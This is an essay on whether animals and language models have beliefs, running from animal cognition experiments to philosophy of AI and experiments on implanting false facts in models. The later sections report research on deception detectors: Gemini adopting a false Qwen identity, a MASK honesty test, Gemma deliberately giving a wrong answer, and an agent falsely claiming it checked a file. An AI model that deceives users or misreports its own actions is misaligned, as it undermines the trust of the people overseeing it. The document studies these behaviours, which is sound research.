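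Researchers have had similar trouble producing habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits, including attempts to repeat the only experiment that had produced them in healthy people by overtraining. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) suggests that some apparent habits are sensible behaviour. Smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes, but they knew they would want more later. A dog that guards its bone after a large meal could likewise know that it will want the bone later, so guarding alone wouldn't show whether the dog was acting from habit.

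A rat that acts from habit hasn't necessarily lost the information about what its action produces. In some experiments, a surprising reward, or an unexpected meal just before the test, made rats sensitive to the value of the food again. Like Ben on his way to the closed bridge, these rats had information that they weren't using. If the propensity view requires a readiness to use information, practice can narrow a rat's belief without removing anything from its memory. Rats never have language, so language can't explain why they use the same information more flexibly at some times than at others.

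### Jays that store food for later

A dog that buries a bone may be providing for a future need. The best-known experiments on this ability are with scrub-jays, which hide food and return for it later.

The jays in Clayton and Dickinson (1998) preferred wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. Each jay hid one of these foods in one part of a tray and, 120 hours later, hid the other in another part. Four hours after that, it could search for both. By then the worms had been hidden for either 4 or 124 hours. Jays that had learned that worms decay searched mainly for worms when the worms were fresh and for peanuts when the worms were old. The experimenters had removed the food before the test, so the birds couldn't have been following its smell.

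The jays' choices depended on what they had learned about worms. A habit of returning to the most recent hiding place would have produced the same choices, because the worms were fresh only when the jay had hidden them last. But another group of jays, which hid food in the same order, had always found fresh worms because the experimenters replaced the old ones, and these jays searched for worms whether they had hidden them first or last. The first group might still have judged the age of a hiding place by how faint their memory of it was, without having any idea of a date.

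In a second study a year later, Clayton and Dickinson fed jays their fill of one food just before letting them search. The birds looked mainly where they had hidden the other food, so which memory they used depended on what they wanted at the time. Emery and Clayton reported in 2001 that jays with experience of stealing other birds' food moved their own food to new places if another jay had watched them hide it. This behavior is probably the closest experimental parallel to a dog guarding a bone, and it shows that jays can use what they know about a hiding place to protect food as well as to find it.

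Two studies from 2007 tested whether jays store food for later needs. Raby and colleagues had jays spend some mornings in a room with breakfast and others in a room without it. When the jays unexpectedly got nuts to store one evening, they put about three times as many in the room without breakfast. Correia and colleagues found that jays that were full of one food still stored it if they had learned that they would want it when they came back, whereas a habit that depended on present appetite would have led them to do the opposite.

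The evidence for planning is weaker than the evidence for memory. Jays that seem to plan might only have learned to store more food in places where they have previously found little. Amodio and colleagues (2021) designed two experiments to distinguish this rule from planning, using a related species, the Eurasian jay. The birds spread their food evenly between the available places, which fits neither explanation.

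The intentional stance works well for the scrub-jays, since an observer can predict most of their choices by asking which food would be best when they recover it. On the propensity view, they have a broader belief than Diamond allows the dog, because they use information about one hiding place to search, to choose between foods and to protect a store from thieves. But all these uses concern food, so Diamond could count them as a single context.

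A failure on such a task may reveal little about an animal's memory. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, none of eight chimpanzees did better than chance at remembering which food was where, even after only 15 minutes. The researchers suspected that their procedure was too demanding. In other experiments, chimpanzees had remembered the location of a food for up to three days.

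### Chimpanzees whose evidence turns out to be bad

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues asked whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) gives figures for four experiments on this question.

In the first two experiments, 15 chimpanzees looked for food that an experimenter had hidden in one of two places. They received a clue pointing to one place and chose, then received a clue pointing to the other and chose again. A strong clue could be seeing the food, and a weak one hearing it inside a shaken box, as 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* explains. The chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often when the stronger clue came second (p < .001 in both).

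The animals would have switched equally often in either order if they had always followed the latest clue, and would never have switched if they had always stuck to their first choice. But a fixed ranking of clues, such as "go where you saw food, and otherwise where you heard it", could explain these results.

The third experiment is harder to explain in this way. It tested whether 22 chimpanzees would reconsider a choice when the clue behind it turned out to be worthless. In one version, a chimpanzee seemed to see food through blurry glass, chose that place, and then discovered a picture of an apple glued to a screen. In the comparison condition, the screen was transparent, so the original clue remained good. In another version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which would account for the noise, or a leaf, which wouldn't. The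 chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often when the new object explained away their evidence, and the effect was similar for sight and sound.

Even if a chimpanzee had learned to avoid boxes that contain stones, that wouldn't explain why the picture had the same effect. If anything, a chimpanzee that approached whatever looked like an apple would have stayed with its first choice. The result rules out the idea that chimpanzees give a sight or a rattle a fixed value, regardless of what they learn later. They might still have followed a larger set of rules about pictures, stones and leaves, but anyone who proposes this has to explain how they acquired those rules.

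In the fourth experiment, 22 chimpanzees saw a competitor choose the opposite place from theirs. Sometimes a chimpanzee could see the competitor receive evidence but couldn't inspect that evidence. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the chimpanzee had it. This result was much closer than the others to the conventional limit for statistical significance (p = .043), so it most needs repeating.

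Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees weigh their evidence reflectively, by thinking about their own grounds for a belief. Christopher Krupenye, an outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, agrees that some reflection is involved but takes no position on what it contains. He says it's unclear how an animal without language would represent a proposition such as "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple in the box". The chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures.

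These results are very favourable for the intentional stance. An observer who asks what a rational animal would believe after each clue can predict when chimpanzees are more likely to switch, including with the glued picture, without needing a separate rule for each object. She shouldn't expect them always to switch when a clue proves worthless, because a rational animal has no reason to prefer the other place if nothing favours it.

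The experiments are less informative about the propensity view. The chimpanzees drew on sights, sounds and another animal's choice, but in every trial they used this information only to choose where to look for food. To learn whether a chimpanzee's belief about the food was broad in Diamond's sense, an experimenter would have to test whether the animal also used that belief to mislead a rival, help a companion or plan a route.

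### What dogs do with what they know

Dogs can remember where someone hid food. In *Observational spatial memory in wolves and dogs*, wolves and dogs found food faster and walked less if they had watched someone hide it than if they hadn't. The advantage held only for the first three or four hiding places they found, after which they apparently relied on smell or searched at random. A dog that only had a habit of searching a yard, or that only tracked the smell of food, would have done equally well whether or not it had watched.

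Dogs also use such memories when they aren't looking for food. In *Effect of shared information and owner behavior on showing in dogs*, dogs watched someone hide their toy while their owners were out of the room. The dogs then had to show their owners where the toy was to get it back and play. It is less clear whether dogs pass on information that is useful only to someone else. *Do Dogs Provide Information Helpfully?* describes a test in which the hidden object could be a dog toy or a notepad that a person had been using. The dogs mainly drew attention to the things they wanted themselves.

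Dogs can use some of what they remember for a purpose they had no reason to expect. Fugazza, Pongrácz and colleagues (2020), in *Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs*, used a small set of actions to teach dogs to repeat what they had done on request. They then asked the dogs to repeat other recent actions, including spontaneous ones from everyday life. The dogs could do so after delays of up to an hour, though less well as time passed. If they had only learned to respond to "repeat" with one of the trained movements, they would have performed the wrong action.

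*Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that dogs fail to carry information into new situations. The researchers tested 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children. Two people took turns to indicate one of two screens, first by crouching beside it, later by lifting something, and finally by making a sound. One person always indicated the screen with a reward behind it, while the other was right only half the time. The researchers wanted to know whether a subject that had learned to distrust the unreliable person's crouching would also distrust that person's first lift.

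None of the three species distinguished between the two people. In later tasks where subjects had to choose between them, they chose the reliable one 49.78 per cent of the time, almost exactly chance. Yet dogs in earlier experiments by other researchers had responded differently to accurate and inaccurate people. Blakey and colleagues point out that the cues in those experiments often stayed the same, so the animals could have relied on simple associations. A dog may therefore learn not to trust a person's pointing without learning anything about the person that it can use in other situations.

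That would be a good example of the narrowness Diamond had in mind, but there are other explanations. A dog that ignored the unreliable person would still have found the reward only half the time, so it lost nothing by following her. Dogs followed the people's indications in about 91 per cent of trials, compared with 58 per cent for pigs, perhaps because dogs are so used to following humans. All three species followed both people less as the experiment went on, so they may have learned to distrust both. The two-year-olds, who were already learning to talk, did no better, so the result doesn't separate humans from other animals.

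The dog result is also compatible with the chimpanzee results. A chimpanzee saw a single clue explained away in front of it, whereas the dogs had to work out a person's reliability over many trials and apply it to a new gesture. Nobody seems to have given dogs the chimpanzees' task.

### Does a dog use what it knows only when it is hungry?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether dogs guard a buried bone when they are full. An experimenter could let dogs watch her bury a bone in one of two places, then feed half of them until they lost interest in food. She could then give each dog a chance to dig, to keep a rival away, and to lead its owner to the bone in return for a game. Dogs that hadn't watched would show how much of the behaviour was due to smell. If the full dogs didn't dig or guard but did lead their owners to the right place, the meal would have changed what they wanted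 but not their ability to use the information. If they couldn't use it even to get a game they wanted, Diamond would have the evidence he needs.

The experimenter could begin without a precise definition of "context". Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, makes a similar point about mental content. Chemists could sort samples of gold by density, hardness and colour before they knew about atomic structure, and they revised their categories as they compared more samples. Comparing several species on the same set of uses could likewise show which differences between contexts matter.

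The claim that animals use what they know "only when hungry" is wrong as a generalization. Thirsty rats learned where salt was and used this when they needed sodium, and scrub-jays stored food that they were too full to want. The claim is probably wrong about dogs too, given what they do to get a toy back, although it might be true of what they know about buried bones. Diamond's broader claim that animals use information in far fewer ways than people do remains plausible, since each of these experiments adds only one or two uses. But the experimenters usually gave the animals only one or two ways to use the information, so we can't tell from the results how many more there might be.

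Rats are the only animals discussed here that experimenters have tested extensively on how they respond when their needs change, and the rats could usually only press a lever. There seem to be no comparable tests of dogs, wolves or pigs. The chimpanzee experiments varied the evidence the animals had but not what they could do with it.

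## Whether language models believe: the arguments

Unlike dogs, jays and chimpanzees, language models have language, and the simplest chatbots can act only through it. Diamond held that only language allows information to be used in any context, so a chatbot ought to be a good candidate for full-fledged belief. If it has picked up that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, it can answer a question about this, translate the answer into French, write a quiz or plan a bus journey. But a sceptic could count all of these as one context, producing text, just as all the jays' uses of their hiding places concerned food.

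Dennett's account faces a different problem. People find it easy to predict a chatbot's answers by treating it as a person who knows geography, but a sentence or two placed before the conversation can change what that person seems to believe.

### Shanahan's case for caution

In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built around a language model, and gets the same answer. Shanahan thought Alice could reasonably say that both of them knew, but he doubted that "knew" meant the same thing in the two cases. Bob understands that Alice is asking him a question and that his answer will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can look in a book, ask someone else or argue the point. BOT can do none of this, and doesn't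 know that anyone has asked it a question.

Shanahan had separate arguments about the bare model and the whole chatbot. The bare model predicts words, he argued, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would amount to knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. He accepted that the model contains knowledge, but so does an encyclopedia, and nobody means it literally when they say Wikipedia knew the answer.

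The nursery rhyme shows that a system can predict a word without registering any fact. But a system might still register facts to help it predict other words, since true statements about Burundi are often the most likely ones to appear in a reference book. Shanahan considered this possibility and replied that, whatever mechanisms training produces, the bare model has nothing outside its text to check its words against.

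Shanahan thought it made sense to ask whether a chatbot has beliefs, because it at least behaves. He still answered no for a simple one like BOT. In his view, only something that can revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world can have beliefs about the world. Stubborn people can still have beliefs on this view, because he required a general ability to revise beliefs and didn't apply the test to each belief.

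Adding a camera doesn't automatically meet the requirement. A model that describes pictures may say "dog" because it has detected a kennel, if dogs and kennels usually appeared together in its training data. Shanahan also discussed SayCan, a robot that does household jobs. Its language model rates how useful each possible action, such as finding a sponge, would be for a task like clearing up a spill, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge whether the action is feasible. If such a robot offered to fetch a cup and did so, a user might say it knew there was a cup nearby. Shanahan thought a careful engineer might still hesitate to say it really understood the situation, since it could do only a few simple things in a controlled setting.

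Some readers took Shanahan to be saying that a chatbot is just a next-word predictor and so can't have beliefs. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) rejects this reading. He was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" without caveats, and he dislikes claims about what belief really is. He traces the word to situations where someone finds something out, such as when one person asks whether a pot is full of water and another walks over, looks in and reports back. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do this. But he thinks the need for caution in using the word gradually lessens as developers add images, then actions such as retrieving web pages or running code, and finally a body in a real or simulated world.

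Many current systems are partway up this scale. An agent asked whether a file is empty can open it and report back, which is a modest version of looking into the pot. But the agent may not retain what it found after the conversation ends.

Shanahan's requirement fits Dennett's account better than Diamond's, because Dennett considers how a system gets its information, while Diamond considers only how the system uses it. A text-only chatbot might therefore satisfy Diamond's account if it used a fact in every task a user could type, even though it could not check the fact for itself.

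### Language agents, theory by theory

Shanahan didn't commit himself to any theory of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, instead took the leading theories one at a time and asked what each implied about language agents. (They wanted to know whether an AI system's life can go well or badly, which on many theories depends on its having beliefs or desires.)

A language agent, as they use the term, combines a language model with files that record its observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. Their main examples are the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory. As the inhabitant moves around the town, a program adds descriptions of what the inhabitant observes to its memory file. The language model rates the importance of these memories, selects the relevant ones,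 draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day.

One inhabitant's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went around the town, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and added their suggestions to the plan. The table lists Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's verdicts on agents like this one.

| Theory | What believing p requires | Does the agent believe things? |
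|---|---|---|
| **Narrow dispositionalism** (Stalnaker, Marcus) | Being disposed to act and reason as if p were true | Yes, since a sentence in its memory file gives it such dispositions |
| **Interpretationism** (Davidson, Dennett) | Behaviour that makes sense as that of a rational agent who believes p | Yes, since little but the party connects its many conversations |
| **Wide dispositionalism** (Schwitzgebel) | The same dispositions, and dispositions to have certain conscious experiences | It is a borderline case if it isn't conscious |
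| **Representationalism** (Fodor) | An inner representation of p with suitable effects | Yes, since the sentence in the file represents p and affects what the agent does |
| **Functionalism based on everyday psychology** (Lewis) | A state that does what people ordinarily take beliefs to do | Yes, since its designers gave the sentences in the file this role |
| **Functionalism based on cognitive science** | A state that does what beliefs do in a scientific theory of the human mind | Perhaps not, since the agent works so differently from a person |

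The propensity view belongs in the first row. Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1984 that to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. This is Hunter's test, revised to allow for Geronimo's mistake about the road. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that even a very simple learning program could have beliefs by Stalnaker's standard if it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goals. Diamond requires more. The party planner uses what it learns in several ways, since a resident's suggestion can affect both its plans and its conversations. That puts it well above the printer, but one party in a simulated town isn't enough to show that it would use the suggestion wherever it mattered.

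The argument from representationalism looks the most straightforward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agent's language of thought is English, so anyone can open the file and read what the agent supposedly believes. But a sentence in the file works as a belief only if the program retrieves it and the network responds to it sensibly, and the file doesn't show how the network will respond. Suppose the file said the party was on 14 February, and the agent kept inviting people for the 20th. We would probably say that it had a note of the date but didn't believe it, as we might say of a person who never looks at her diary.

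The file also contains nothing about Burundi unless somebody in Smallville mentions it. Whatever the agent knows about African geography comes from the network's training, and the argument about stored sentences doesn't apply to that. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are doubtful about a language model that isn't part of such an agent, because it may not have desires stable enough for it to count as an agent. The verdicts in the table therefore don't settle whether a plain chatbot believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

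### From answering a question to believing the answer

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim much more. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, and that it can know, believe, want and wonder about things.

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question, rather than from a theory of belief or how the network works. They then rely on ordinary connections between mental abilities: someone who answers a question knows something, and someone who knows something believes it. They don't think ChatGPT's errors count against its having beliefs, since people make errors too.

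The first connection is the doubtful one. The printer's light answers the owner's question about whether there is any paper, but this doesn't persuade Diamond that the printer believes anything. A single correct reply from ChatGPT is no better evidence of belief. Cappelen and Dever have a stronger case when they consider many abilities together, because ChatGPT can also explain its answer, apply it to a new problem or withdraw it when a user objects. Their argument is then close to Dennett's, since they are saying that attributing a large set of attitudes to ChatGPT makes the best sense of everything it does.

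Cappelen and Dever also disagree with Shanahan about where to begin. He starts with human life, where he thinks the word "belief" naturally belongs, and asks how far a machine has moved towards it. They think philosophers have built assumptions about human beings into their theories of language and mind, and should remove them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees that the assumptions are there. Neither starting point settles whether language models have beliefs. We have to start from human beings because they are the only believers everyone agrees about, but this doesn't tell us which of their features matter for belief.

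In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers set researchers the goal of "thought logging", which means examining a system's insides to keep a running record of the propositions it believes, wants to be true or considers probable. A reliable log would be excellent evidence about the Burundi case, because researchers could see whether the same item appeared when the model answered the question and when it planned the bus journey.

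On Dennett's account, a system could have beliefs that would not appear in any such log. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any inner state that represents discovered attacks in general. The pattern would be real in Dennett's sense even though nobody could find it by inspecting the machine.

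Dennett's best-known comments on language models were about their dangers. In his 2023 *Atlantic* essay "The Problem with Counterfeit People", he warned that AI could now produce fake people who pass for real ones online. He said that even experts find it almost impossible to resist taking the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly. *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (Carter, 2024), published just after his death that April, reports his fear that AI could end human civilisation.

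Neither warning settles whether language models have beliefs. On Dennett's definition, they do only if the intentional stance predicts their behavior reliably and in many situations. It isn't enough that we can't help treating them as if they had beliefs, since people also can't help seeing motives in moving triangles. Eleni Angelou argues in *The Intentional Stance LLMs Edition* (2024) that the stance is the best tool available for explaining language models, and that researchers who experiment on them already use its vocabulary everywhere. This is good evidence that the stance is convenient, but to know whether it meets Dennett's standard, we would also have to know how often its predictions fail.

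### Which system is the believer?

Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to test "deception detectors", tools that would reveal when an AI system is deliberately misleading people. To test one, researchers need clear examples of a model that says one thing and believes another, so they first have to establish what the model believes. Smith and his colleagues tried to apply a definition very like Dennett's, judging whether a model has a belief by how well ascribing that belief predicts what the model does. They found this hard to do with chatbots because the chatbots' apparent beliefs change so easily.

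In one case, they gave Google's model Gemini an instruction saying it was Qwen, another company's model. They had hoped to produce a simple lie, but Gemini kept presenting itself as Qwen. They found it very difficult to stop this without strong evidence that Gemini couldn't be Qwen or prompts designed to override its instructions. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. They concluded that the first instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

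Another case came from MASK, a set of tests of honesty in AI models. The model had to play a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, where there had been an incident nobody else knew about. When the president asked whether everything was secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and added descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze. By MASK's scoring, the reply would count as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues thought Gemini was more likely to be writing fiction. When they asked it who would probably write instructions like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, though they recognised that the question itself could have prompted that guess.

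The believer here could be at least three things: the network, whose weights stay the same whatever the instructions are; the assistant, which has read a particular set of instructions in this conversation; or the character, an agent who believes that the president is standing in front of him.

Dennett's definition can help us decide which believer to posit, because different believers would do different things next. After the MASK conversations, Smith and colleagues asked the model to stop role-playing and talk about itself. This request would baffle a secret service agent. An assistant that had been writing a story would drop the story, and Gemini nearly always did, identifying itself as a Google model. So we predict the conversation better by ascribing beliefs to an assistant that is playing an agent than by ascribing them to the agent. In the Qwen case, nothing as simple as this request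 separated the assistant from its role, and an observer could predict most of what it said by supposing that it believed it was Qwen.

But this belief can't belong to the network. Developers usually run one network in many conversations at once, and in most of them it produces the answer "Gemini". If we ascribe beliefs to the network, we have to say either that it believes it is Gemini and sometimes fails to use this information, or that it has no settled belief about its name. We can instead ascribe beliefs to the assistant in each conversation. Then one assistant believes it is Qwen, the others believe they are Gemini, and each is consistent.

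For the propensity view, this choice also determines which contexts count. The assistant may use its supposed identity in everything it does within the Qwen conversation, such as describing its history or comparing itself with rivals, but the network uses "I am Qwen" in almost none of its conversations. Diamond wrote about people and dogs, which each carry their information in one body, so he had no reason to say which conversations to include. Rowbottom's idea that belief shifts with the situation may suit an assistant better than it suited Ben. It was hard to say what Ben believed about the bridge while he was asleep, but an assistant does nothing between conversations that would require us to say what it believes.

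### When the believer is a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that an assistant is a character that the network simulates. If so, there may seem to be no real believer, since nobody thinks that the characters in a novel have beliefs.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini constructed the hardest version of this problem they could. They imagined a novelist who gives her characters complete sets of beliefs and desires, works out what each would do, and writes it down. Her characters' "beliefs" then affect what happens in the story much as the party planner's do. They considered the reply that only real things can have beliefs, where being real involves having causal powers and not depending on someone else's mind. Chalmers discussed both conditions in 2022 but was suspicious of the second because it seems to make mental states themselves unreal.

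They preferred a condition based on puppets. A marionette's behavior could be as complex as we like, but every movement comes from the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggested that a thing has beliefs of its own only if we can explain what it does without referring to someone else's thoughts about what it is doing. This excludes the novelist's characters and, they thought, companies too. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she does so because of her own beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

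By this condition, whether an assistant is a marionette depends on the network. If the network has no thoughts about what the assistant says, the assistant isn't a marionette, and being a character doesn't prevent it from having beliefs. If the network does have such thoughts, and plans the assistant's words as a novelist would, the assistant is a marionette, but the network has beliefs. So someone who thinks nothing in the system has beliefs needs a reason other than that the assistant is a character.

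Dennett could also apply the condition to Stich's organic puppets, whose Martian operators never reveal themselves. He could then deny, as most people would, that the puppets have beliefs. But he would have to admit that the source of behaviour matters as well as the pattern.

### What does a chatbot want, and what does it do?

An observer who uses the intentional stance has to ascribe desires along with beliefs. For an animal, Smith and colleagues suggest starting with the desires to feed, flee, fight and mate, but they know of no such list for a language model. "Reduce errors in training" describes what shaped the network, but an assistant is no more likely to want this than a dog is to want as many descendants as possible. Frankish (2024) raises the same difficulty in *What are large language models doing?*. If a person produced a chatbot's replies, we would assume that she wanted to be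 cooperative and believed that her words would achieve this. Frankish asks whether we should assume the same of the chatbot.

Which belief we attribute to a chatbot depends on which desire we attribute to it. A chatbot that replies "Burundi" may want to inform the user and believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda. It may instead want to say whatever a knowledgeable assistant would say, and believe only that such an assistant would say "Burundi". As with Manski's proposers, we can't tell from one act which pair of desire and belief is correct.

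A second act can help to show what a model wanted when it performed the first. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's model Gemma often gave a wrong letter, which on its own looks like an attempt to deceive the user. But Gemma then explained that it had answered wrongly on purpose to disrupt the user's plan, and a model that wanted to deceive would be expected to keep quiet about that. Smith and colleagues thought it more likely that Gemma was trying to refuse the request while still following the instruction to reply with a letter, although it may have wanted to deceive and been unable to hold back the explanation.

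We also have little to compare a chatbot's words with. We learn what Daniel believes about low-wage workers from how he acts in the diner as well as from what he says in a seminar. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two conflicting statements and no particular reason to treat either as its belief. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend studying agents, whose actions can conflict with what they say. An agent that claims to have checked a file it never opened is much easier to interpret than a chatbot that gives two answers to one question.

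### Block's machine

Suppose we have found a system that always says the right thing. The philosopher Ned Block argued that this wouldn't be enough. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation as sensibly as a person, using this method:

1. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because there are only so many things that anyone can type in an hour.
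2. An interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints that conversation's second sentence.
3. The interrogator replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one, and prints its fourth sentence. It goes on in this way until the hour is up.

To make the replies convincing, the programmers might have the machine always say what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Block thought the machine would still have "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of and put on the list. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but this isn't evidence that he is good at chess.

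Block didn't think it mattered that the machine could only type. A robot's eyes could deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of such series would be possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list the best response to each one. Such a robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation.

Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, but his machine is also a problem for Dennett. If we treat it as an agent with Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires, we can predict it as well as we could predict her, so by Dennett's 1981 definition it would have her beliefs. The puppet condition would exclude the machine, because each reply comes from some programmer's thoughts about that reply, but Dennett's definition has no such condition.

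The machine may also be a problem for the propensity view, depending on how we read Diamond. Suppose Aunt Bertha's printer has run out of paper. Block's robot would buy some, borrow some from a neighbour, or put off printing, whichever made sense at the time. If believing that the paper has run out is only a tendency to behave appropriately whenever the lack of paper matters, the robot has a full-fledged belief.

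However, Diamond writes of *using* information, and the robot has no single piece of information about the paper that it uses repeatedly. It has a separate entry for every situation. These entries are an extreme case of the direct rules that an intervening variable would replace, and no inner state connects them. Stich and Evans would deny that the robot has beliefs because nothing in it combines with anything else. Diamond could deny it too if he required one state of information to underlie the different uses, but he would then have to give up the idea that only the pattern of behaviour matters, which his definition otherwise leaves open.

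### Could the table exist?

The usual defence of the intentional stance is that no such table could exist. The main idea comes from Dennett's *True Believers*, which argued that brains must have some way to avoid a "combinatorial explosion", a rapid growth in the number of combinations a system has to deal with. A table has no way to avoid it. Suppose the interrogator had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, far fewer than a real conversation allows. The machine would need 1,000 replies for the first turn and a million for the second. By the 27th turn, it would need 10<sup>81</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an hour leaves time for many more turns.

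The numbers are even larger for a real language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could take in 2,048 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the number of possible inputs of that length has more than 9,600 digits. Smith and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody could store GPT-3's output for every input.

Block anticipated the objection that his machine is possible only in a strange sense, and his example still works as an argument about definitions. If having beliefs is just fitting a pattern, then anything that fitted the pattern would have them, even a machine too big to build. Dennett can't dismiss the example just because it is fantastic, since he relied on Martians and Twin Earth himself. But his account is also a claim about how we can tell what has beliefs in the actual world, and there the objection is a good one, because anything of ordinary size that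 could talk like Aunt Bertha for an hour would have to work out most of its replies from something much more compact than a list.

This applies to language models too. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable values, far fewer than its possible inputs, so it can't be a complete table of replies. Nor did any programmer think of each reply in advance, as Block's programmers did. But counting doesn't rule out a mixture. A model might have memorised answers to the most common questions and use shortcuts that work for many of the rest. Smith and colleagues accept that a system could be partly like Block's machine. The reply "Burundi" could easily come from the memorised part.

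Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in a stored list of unknown origin. Even if it gets 120 test questions right, we have no reason to trust it on the next one. Worden thinks we are in the same position with any large neural network, because the only theory of how it works is a catalogue of billions of connection strengths.

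This overlooks the possibility of a short description at a higher level. The Go-playing network that Orseau and colleagues discussed is also a huge list of numbers, but an opponent who knows that it plays to win can predict a good deal about it. Similarly, "it believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda" is a short theory of a language model, and it predicts replies to questions that nobody has asked before. Worden is right that a run of correct answers can't guarantee the next one. But if the model had memorised only the answer to the usual question, it would probably fail if asked which border a traveller crosses when heading north out of Burundi, or which of the two countries a migrating bird reaches first on its way to Cape Town.

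## Experiments on whether language models use a fact across contexts

On the propensity view, a model that believes Burundi is south of Rwanda should use this information wherever it matters, including when nobody asks about it. This is hard to test with Burundi because the model's training text probably covers the bus routes and border posts too, so a model that handles all of these correctly may only be repeating what it has read. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a false fact. Ordinary text doesn't describe how bakeries would work if cakes baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, so a model that plans for such a bakery can't have copied the plan from there.

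### Early tests: reversed questions and edited facts

Two studies from 2023 found that models used new facts very narrowly. In "The Reversal Curse", Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 and an early Llama model on invented facts, such as that a named person had composed a particular piece of music. Models trained on sentences that put the name first could describe the person, but when asked who composed the piece, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

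The models could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the original statement was in the prompt, but not when they had learned it in training.

Developers can reduce the problem by training on more varied text. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues did this by also training models on passages with the words in reverse order. Documents that state a fact both ways should also help. But a model that has seen both orders may have learned two separate associations, so its success wouldn't show that it can reverse a fact by itself.

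The other study, by Cohen and colleagues, tested for "ripple effects", the changes to related facts that should follow when one fact is edited. For example, if researchers edit a model so that it names a different father for someone, it should also name different brothers and sisters. The editing methods of the time mostly changed only the edited answer. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

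### Three ways to implant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested much more distant consequences. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. The facts were of four kinds:

- events after the end of the model's training data, for example that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
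- false versions of earlier events, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious errors, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which the fact was true, with supporting evidence and some consequences. They then compared three methods of getting the model to accept the fact.

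The simplest method was a prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the one that worked best. Another method, AlphaEdit, changes some of the network's weights to link a subject such as "cake baking" to a new object such as "450°F". AlphaEdit handles one short sentence at a time, so the researchers had to break each story into many small claims.

The last method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the false fact as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

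| | Prompt | Direct edit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
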